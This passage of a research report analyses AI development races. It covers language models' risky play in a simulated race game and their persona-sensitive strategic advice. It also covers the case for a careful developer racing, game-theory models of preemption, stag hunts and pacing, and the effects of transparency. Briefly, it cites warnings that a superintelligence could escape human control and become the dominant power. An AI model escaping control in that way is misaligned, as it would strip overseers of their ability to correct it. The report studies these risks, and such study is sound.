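Players with similar average rates of Unsafe play can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but unlike them it hardly reacted to its rival. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost all the time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Judging by its average, it mostly played Safe at 60%. This is close to the strategy with the highest joint payoff, which is for both players to play Unsafe at 10% and Safe at 60% and 90%. People responded far less to the size of the risk than Claude did.

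Most of the models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in players' first five rounds, though 13% of the records, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. Human players showed all eleven patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model that matches the average person therefore can't stand in for a population of people in a simulated race.

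In an earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also found differences between companies' models. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with older models and described Google's as ruthless, OpenAI's as very cooperative and Anthropic's as the most forgiving. The high rates for Gemini in the AI race fit this description. But the two OpenAI models differ from each other by 37 points, so a company's current models do not reliably predict how its next one will play.

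Pham and colleagues ran the three-, four- and five-player games with only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither played Unsafe steadily more often as players were added, although in Han and colleagues' model, adding players widens the dilemma. The results are a weak test of this effect because adding players also changed the payoffs. Under the game's formula, when everyone plays Safe in a round, each player gains a third of a unit with three players, gains nothing with four, and loses 0.2 units with five.

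The larger races also show why the effect of position is hard to interpret. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its moves when leading and 33% when last. With the most risk-seeking personas, it played Unsafe in 63% of its moves when leading and 50% when last. The order probably reversed because Unsafe moves put players in front, so the leaders included more of the players that were already taking risks. The same selection effect could distort comparisons between people who are ahead and people who are behind.

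It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Newer models may do much better, although five of the seven were small, cheap versions of their makers' models. A Safe move does not prove that a model took the danger into account.

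### When models advise the people who decide

Senior business leaders already use language models for advice on decisions and strategy, according to the director of a business school's AI programmes in Aarts, *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders Perspectives*. The advice may be less tailored than it looks. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) describes thousands of simulations in which leading models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's circumstances.

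If competing developers took advice from the same model, their choices would be linked. When two developers decide independently and each has an even chance of rushing, one rushes alone half the time. If both follow the same model's recommendation, they either both take care or both rush, so shared advice could help or harm. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models typically defected in games such as the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated more when told that the other player was similar to them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found a tendency to cooperate in two other games, though the results depended on the prompt and the model.

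AI developers would presumably consult their own models, and different companies' models might give conflicting advice. In the race game, Google's models chose Unsafe more than twice as often as Anthropic's. The effect of personas is a greater concern, because an executive who describes the company as bold may get a bold recommendation and mistake it for an independent opinion. None of these studies examined whether AI companies act on such advice when they decide how much effort to put into safety.

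### How far the results carry over to companies

The prize in the experiment with people was worth £2, but two studies of television game shows measured cooperation at much higher stakes. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied a British show in which two finalists chose whether to split a prize or try to steal it, often with more than a year's salary at stake. Half of the 286 contestants chose to split, and contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports that cooperation on a similar American show did not vary with prizes from $200 to $16,000, and that stakes generally make little difference up to a few weeks' earnings. These results give no reason to expect more care when the prize is larger, but the prizes on both shows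 were far smaller than what AI companies stand to win.

A more serious difference is that, in the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, and the rival lost nothing from it. AI companies can pass part of the harm to others, so they have less reason to be careful than these participants, who still played Unsafe more than half the time.

People may also react differently to a danger they share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier experiment on climate change in which groups of six had to collect €120 from their own funds or risk losing whatever they had kept. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose with the risk, but most groups narrowly missed the target. Even when failure meant a 90% chance of losing everything, only about half succeeded.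 That experiment had a known target and no prize for coming first, so it can't show how people would race if one player's disaster ruined both.

Participants in the AI race also saw every Unsafe move immediately, whereas developers can see a rival's progress much more easily than its precautions. Developers may therefore respond to a rival's safety choices more slowly than participants did, or respond to what they suspect the rival is doing. Falling behind could influence developers more than it influenced participants, although the evidence that participants reacted to it is weaker than the evidence that they reacted to rivals' safety choices.

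Companies could be more or less cautious than individuals. A safety team or board can stop an impulsive decision, but investors and sales targets can make it harder to accept second place. Companies can also negotiate, unlike the paired participants. Expert role-playing games about AI races include more of these pressures but are less tightly controlled than the experiment.

Finally, every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round. Comparing them with people who played alone for the same payoffs, or against a rival for a smaller prize, would test more directly whether racing makes people less careful.

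## Racing so that a less careful developer does not win

The people in that experiment could gain only money by winning. A developer may also want to win because it fears what a less careful rival would do with the same technology. It reasons that if someone is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it should be the one to do it. A developer that sincerely believes this may keep racing even if it would gladly give up the commercial rewards.

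Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer racing so that a less careful one does not win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that its founders left OpenAI because the pace there alarmed them. Amodei writes that the company aimed to make AI across the industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic. American politicians and executives make a similar argument about China.

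The argument for racing has four premises: someone will build the technology whatever the developer does, the developer is more careful than its rivals, it can use a lead to improve safety, and its participation doesn't speed up its rivals by more than it gains.

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the last premise. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the risk is 30% if an existing competitor wins but 20% if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk by 3.3 percentage points. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and hurrying adds more than 3.3 points to the risk, whoever wins, then its entry raises the overall risk.

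If any developer can cause a disaster, one that is safer than its rivals can still raise the total risk by joining the race. Two developers that each have an independent 30% risk have a 51% chance of at least one disaster. Adding a third with a 10% risk raises the total to 56%. To make up for its own risk, the newcomer would have to cut each rival's risk to about 26%, by taking business from them or by changing how they work.

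### Would someone build it anyway?

Several companies have models close to the frontier, so the race would continue if one of them dropped out. That company's researchers and customers would presumably go to the others. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

The argument for racing holds only if someone else would otherwise build powerful AI about as soon. It is hard to deny that someone would build it eventually, but a delay of a few years would give safety research and legislation time to catch up. Each company takes its rivals' progress as given, and they do the same with its progress, so their shared belief that nobody can stop the race helps to keep it going. A law that bound them all could make the argument's premise false, at least within one country.

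Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they want AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

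Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so these two sources are not independent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by three other researchers, also concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Austrian research institute oiip, however, considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for both countries. If oiip is right, China's current plans are only limited reassurance, because a government can change its plans when it sees a rival about to win. The evidence suggests that American developers could slow down somewhat without losing the lead to China, but not that they could stop permanently.

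### Are "we" the more careful ones?

Developers differ in how careful they are. Anthropic published more technical safety research than any other company in the Future of Life Institute's count, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

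A developer is poorly placed to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. It knows about its own unpublished precautions but not about theirs, so it will tend to underestimate its rivals' care even if it is trying to be fair. Its staff's careers and shares also depend on the answer.

A developer that is careful now may not stay careful at the end of a close race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any team would choose complete safety if it had no competitors, but all teams reduce safety when they have competitors. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause suggests that expectations about rivals can change a careful company's commitments too.

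### Can a developer turn a lead into safety?

The same model supports this premise when all the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. A careful leader might also use its AI to protect others. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

However, a lead improves safety in the first way only if the leader uses it up by slowing down. The same lead brings revenue, recruits and influence, so the leader has a reason to keep putting off the slowdown. If the necessary safety work takes two years and the lead lasts six months, the leader will still have an unsafe model when its rival catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

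It also warns that a superintelligence might escape human control and become the dominant power itself, in which case it would matter little which company or country had built the system. A developer that races for safety's sake must therefore be able to tell whether its system is safe, and be willing to stop if it is not.

### Does taking part speed up the others?

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Two models are consistent with this. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms lead to an earlier and riskier AGI. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when one developer does, so a developer that keeps up its pace also keeps its rivals moving fast.

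OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have raced each other without Anthropic, as its defenders can point out, but a third strong competitor can still add to the pressure. Nobody has measured how much faster the other two move because Anthropic exists, so we can't tell whether the harm from its participation exceeds the break-even point in the example above. Anthropic's strongest defence is that it has also made its rivals more careful.

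### The race to the top

Amodei calls this influence a race to the top. He means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using market-like forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Hiring is one such force. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Publication works more directly, because other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Its detailed risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

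Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but thinks it could lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about a practice. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention the practice because they think the company wants to hear it. The evidence for this mechanism also comes mainly from Amodei's own account.

Safety frameworks are a better test, because outsiders can see who adopted them and when. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven other companies had published their own: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

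Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for this. METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit helped it spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having detailed policies before the summit, so nine of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic did so afterwards. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had still not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai.

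The frameworks also vary in substance. METR found that nine of the twelve defined capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. A company can therefore copy a safety practice but leave out its most demanding parts.

Laws may be the more important result. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. These rules can apply to companies that recruits and customers would never have persuaded. But the Californian law lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company could comply and still have low standards.

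More fundamentally, Mowshowitz argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also believes that the "top" everyone is racing towards is still woefully inadequate. If so, a modest improvement in safeguards would not make up for reaching dangerous capabilities years earlier.

Amodei replies that the race to the top works better for a leading company, which has more influence over the others, but admits in a footnote that it also works to some extent for one that is behind. The history of the frameworks supports the footnote, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs well before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. A developer may need to be close enough to the frontier for others to take it seriously, but it apparently doesn't have to be first.

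### How both sides can move too early

Tan's 2025 model of preemption (acting early to stop a rival from acting first) describes how two developers that each want to keep the other from winning can both end up acting against their own interests.

Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, if its AI is safe, wins a prize worth V. If the AI is not safe, both players suffer a loss D. The probability of safety, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

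π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>,

where λ measures how fast safety research makes progress. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The difference between them is πV − I. The expected loss from a disaster cancels out because each player suffers it whichever one deploys. A player that expects its rival to deploy at any moment therefore weighs only the prize and the cost.

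Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 100, the cost is 8, and AGI is currently 80% likely to be safe. Tan's formulas then give the following results.

| Loss to each player from a disaster | Payoff for deploying first | Payoff for coming second | Advantage of being first | Prize needed for deployment to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 42 | −30 | 72 | 47.5 |
| 600 | −48 | −120 | 72 | 160 |
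| 1,200 | −168 | −240 | 72 | 310 |

In all three cases, going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 10. When the loss is 600, deploying makes sense on its own merits only if the prize is worth more than 160. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Deploying there is a bad bet, but each player prefers making the bet to letting its rival make it. A larger potential disaster widens the region without making either player more cautious. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares such an AI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but in a winner-takes-all race between Washington and Beijing, each may fear defeat more than the explosion.

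Both players would do better by waiting. Suppose λ is 0.5 per year, so that AGI is 80% safe after 3.2 years of research and 95% safe after six. With a loss of 600, deploying at 95% gives the winner 57 and the loser −30. A player that deploys first at 80% gets −48, which is worse than losing when the other player deploys at 95%.

The players can't keep to this plan without a binding commitment. If one of them intends to deploy at 95%, the other can deploy a day earlier and get about 57 instead of −30. The first player then has a reason to deploy a day before that, and so on. This stops only when the expected prize no longer covers the cost of deploying. In this example, that happens after two months, when AGI is 92% likely to cause a disaster. Real executives would presumably stop long before that, so the example is more useful for explaining why an agreed date wouldn't hold than for predicting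 when anyone would deploy.

The problem gets worse if each player believes that it is the safer one. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first then seems to add ten percentage points of risk. If the loss from a disaster is 600, this raises the advantage of going first by 60, from 72 to 132. Each player would even deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to keep the other from deploying. The more a player fears a disaster, the more it wants to hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong about who is safer.

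Tan concludes that "warning shots", limited accidents that many people hope would persuade developers to slow down, may not have that effect. An accident that makes both players think a disaster would be worse does not change the race if they consider themselves equally safe, and speeds it up if each considers itself safer than the other. An accident could still help by leading governments to change the payoffs, for example by having the players share the prize. In the example at 80% safety, going first is no longer worthwhile if the second player receives more than 45% of the prize.

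The model's assumptions limit how far this applies. It has two players with the same costs and the same rate of progress on safety, although Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more players. They can make AGI safer only by waiting, whereas real developers can also put more people and computing power into safety work. The cancellation also depends on the rival being ready to deploy at almost the same time. If a player knew that its rival could not deploy for another year, it could use that year to raise the probability of safety from 80% to 88%. With a loss of 600, its payoff would rise from −48 to 7, so it would wait.

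This is the best case for the premise that a lead can let a developer be more careful. But the leader must know it is ahead, and the pressure returns as the rival catches up. A lagging rival that sees the leader about to deploy may also rush out an unsafe system.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Developers often have to guess whether a rival is about to move, and talk of a race can influence their guesses. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict.

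The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the payoffs given earlier, a developer is careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If repeated talk of a race lowers that estimate from 60% to 40% on both sides, both will rush, although neither wanted to. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would rush with or without the talk.

Race rhetoric can also weaken the rules that would restrain everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI companies use national security to argue against regulation. Transformer gives an example from 2024, when California was considering a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

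People who talk about the race often stand to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One of them came to see this as a sales pitch. Such motives are a reason to ask for independent evidence, though they don't make a claim false.

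The effect abroad is harder to establish. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it describes a plausible way for one country's rhetoric to weaken advocates of caution in the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accordingly urges the United States to avoid provoking a race that China has not yet joined.

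However, refusing to name a real race does not end it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) accepts that the race narrative is harmful but notes that, in practice, an AI race was already well established. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the race among American companies is real. Their investors, sales targets and contracts for computing power would remain even if everyone stopped using the word. Naming the race can also help restrain it. For example, the employees who petitioned Washington cited competitive pressure as a reason for common rules.

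Describing AI development as a contest to win, rather than a problem to solve together, can therefore help create a race. This argument is most persuasive for the United States and China, which are still unsure of each other's aims. It is less persuasive for the leading American companies, which see each other's new models every few months and would have commercial reasons to hurry even if nobody called it a race.

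## When mutual restraint can hold without a government

Developers could restrain themselves without a law if each preferred to be careful whenever its rivals were. They would have this preference in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the common view that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who think the race is unavoidable. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable, because either side could break out of it and a lead of months might become permanent. Hunter Ash argued that a country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve to answer an attack, but one that has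 stopped building AI has nothing to answer with if its rival secretly finishes a working system. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

Ash is right that a developer can't retaliate after losing a race that is truly over. But that matters only if the rival's system works, so the argument depends on how likely that system is to fail.

### How the risk of ruin changes the game

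Katja Grace makes this dependence explicit in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace's arms race starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which building costs a player 1, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that costs both players 10. Building alone then has an expected payoff of 9 − 20q, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the rival builds, a player's expected payoff is −1 − 10q from building too and −10 from abstaining.

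In Grace's example, q is 50% and each player does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. The same formulas give a stag hunt for any q between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above 90% neither player has a reason to build, whatever the other does.

These thresholds are high because Grace's example makes catastrophe no worse than losing. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, winning is worth W, losing costs W, and doom costs D. Building alone is worse than a joint pause if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, so the game is a stag hunt when

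q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. One commenter pointed out that some leaders may see it roughly that way, for example because they expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. Much of the dispute is therefore about what leaders value.

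The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a developer fears losing, the more it must trust its rival to pause before pausing itself. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk of doom is 15%, a developer should pause if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing becomes twice as bad, it must be at least 72% sure.

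The post assumes that the first AI can stop all later ones, so a second developer that rushes adds no danger. If a second rushing developer does add danger, the game can also be a game of chicken. The table shows four cases in which losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing.

| Risk if one developer rushes | Risk if both rush | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a rushing rival | Game |
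|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Rush | Rush | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | Rush | Be careful | Chicken |
| 15% | 20% | Be careful | Rush | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | Be careful | Be careful | No dilemma |

A developer's best reply to a careful rival depends on the risk from one developer rushing alone, and its best reply to a rushing rival depends on how much risk it would add by rushing too. Two independent risks of 5% add up to about 10%, so at these values the developers are in a game of chicken only if they make each other more reckless.

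*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a system powerful enough to provide that advantage would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and building it fast enough to beat every rival would leave little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw the danger might also attack data centres or steal the model.

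This is a good reply to anyone who stresses the size of the prize and ignores the risk. It doesn't settle the matter, because the prize and the disaster can both grow while the ratio between them stays the same. It also applies less well to companies competing for next year's revenue, which is worth having even without a decisive advantage. Such companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma over ordinary precautions and a stag hunt over the most dangerous systems.

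The players may not face the same choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of unequal capability, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Both pause if losing control would be bad enough, and both race if it would be mild enough. In between, the result can be a stag hunt or an outcome they call subversion, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. More trust would not prevent subversion, since the laggard prefers to race even when it is sure that the leader has paused.

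### What developers' behaviour reveals

The fact that developers are racing does not show what game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when racing is not in their interest, like cities hurrying to pull in wooden horses without knowing what is inside. Grace also wrote in *Time* in 2023 that the payoffs for researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune can differ from those for society. A race might therefore be worthwhile for the people running it even if it is a mistake for everyone else.

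Executives' statements are slightly more informative. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and Amodei's agreement that a joint pause would be better for the world. Neither man gave up anything by making these statements. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, because it concerns what he would do if others were careful. Amodei's fits a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since players in both games prefer joint care to joint rushing.

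### Five conditions for cooperation

Developers can also change the game. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely, where cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of safety effort while still competing on everything else. The first is high trust that others will cooperate, and the other four concern payoffs. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, a developer had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. The table shows how modest changes to the payoffs reduce that figure.

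| Condition | What it means | Example of a change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain more from joint care | Both careful: 4 to 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | Careful alone: 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | Rushing alone: 3 to 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Joint rushing is worse for both | Both rush: 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

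When customers pay more for safe models, developers gain more from mutual restraint and lose less if they show restraint while a rival rushes. Liability reduces the advantage of rushing, while a close race increases it.

How well these conditions work depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone achieves nothing, and only a greater shared upside or a lower advantage can make it best for a developer to be careful when its rival is. In chicken, trust is harmful because a developer that expects its rival to be careful will rush. With the payoffs given earlier, it is careful only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be careful. A campaign to build trust between developers could therefore backfire if its organisers misjudged which game the developers were in.

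Other industries offer some evidence that companies can cooperate on safety. Askell and her co-authors cite two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. If that is the reason, the scheme's success depends partly on government regulation.

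### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the models so far, each developer chooses once between working carefully and rushing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, which is closer to how AI companies behave. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

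Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the frontier is already above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

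If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, its profit per unit of time is

e<sup>αA − βB</sup>,

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance together at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always move at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

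We can see when pacing pays by starting both firms level on the threshold. If they pace, they face no hazard and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, the present value of those profits, relative to profits at the start, is

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the firms run a hazard λ. Suppose for simplicity that λ is constant above the threshold. A hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

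1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The discount rate cancels out. The right-hand side is the growth that firms give up by pacing, so pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least that large. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10% per unit of time in a race and 5% with pacing, so pacing benefits both firms if the hazard is at least 5% per unit of time. When the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard. The effective hazard can depend on r.

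### Why passing the line is not enough

Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down. The model includes only profits, so the public may still want them to slow down. Above 5%, pacing is a Nash equilibrium, but racing may be one too.

The second cutoff is the hazard above which a leader gains by slowing down alone. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. In the meantime its profits grow at gα − β instead of α − β, so it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. This lost growth is the second cutoff, which is higher than the first. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is 15%.

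| Effective hazard per unit of time | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing only |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing throughout. The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival responds by pacing too.

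The width of this region is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. Mistrust can therefore cause a race under more conditions when rivalry is stronger. Faster safety progress shrinks the region and lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%.

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by both threatening to race forever if either one departs from the plan. This threat punishes cheating as harshly as possible, but a false alarm would end cooperation for good, so it handles errors even worse than tit for tat does.

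Even in regions where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not slow down if safety is too far behind. With a hazard of 10%, a discount rate of 15%, and firms that are level but above the threshold, the paper's formulas imply that the firms will pause if safety can catch up within 3.2 units of time. If it would take longer, they race, because waiting means giving up growth while still being unsafe. Delay may therefore rule out an agreement that would have held earlier.

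The figure of 5% also depends on modest growth. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be 0.69, and with g = 0.5 the first cutoff would be 0.35 per year. A race would then need about a 29% chance of disaster in its first year before pacing became more profitable. This is only a rough guide, because the formula holds only if firms discount future profits faster than profits grow, which is hard to believe when profits double every year. But it suggests that the profit motive alone will not restrain a booming industry unless the danger is extreme. Firms that also care about harm to others would slow down at a lower hazard.

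### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, so a rival sees their progress late. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden, and affects neither profit nor risk, until the firm deploys it after a lag L. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a capability lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

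Pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%, the paper's formula gives these limits for a constant hazard:

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 1.0 |
| 8% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 5.8 |

Below the first cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing even with perfect information about each other's progress. When pacing is only slightly better than racing, they can sustain it only if they see each other's progress almost immediately. Above the second cutoff, the hazard alone deters racing, so a lag in seeing that progress doesn't matter.

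Firms may therefore gain by revealing internal progress before deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company could do this. A public statement by the company would be less useful, since a firm racing in secret would have good reason to deny it.

### Does transparency help or harm?

This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous, because the two models make different assumptions. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so information can lead them to gamble but can't help them respond to one another. In the newer model, firms keep watching each other and can respond when a rival speeds up, so information makes cheating less attractive.

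Real developers are in both situations. A benchmark result can show a laggard that it must take risks to catch up, and can also show the leader that the laggard has broken a promise to slow down. Transparency is more likely to help if developers have some restraint to monitor and enough time to respond, and more likely to harm if they have agreed on nothing and expect the next model to decide the race.

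*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. The 2013 formulas illustrate why the size of the lead matters. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, uninformed teams choose a safety level of 0.5, while a leader that knows its lead chooses a level equal to that lead. Disclosure therefore makes the winner safer if the lead is more than 0.5, which happens in one race out of four, and less safe in the other three.

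Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows that transparency can also do harm when firms can respond. In the model, stopping is permanent and a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. When the danger is high, each firm would rather stop second, as in the game of chicken, but unlike in chicken, it wants to stop once its rival has. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs.

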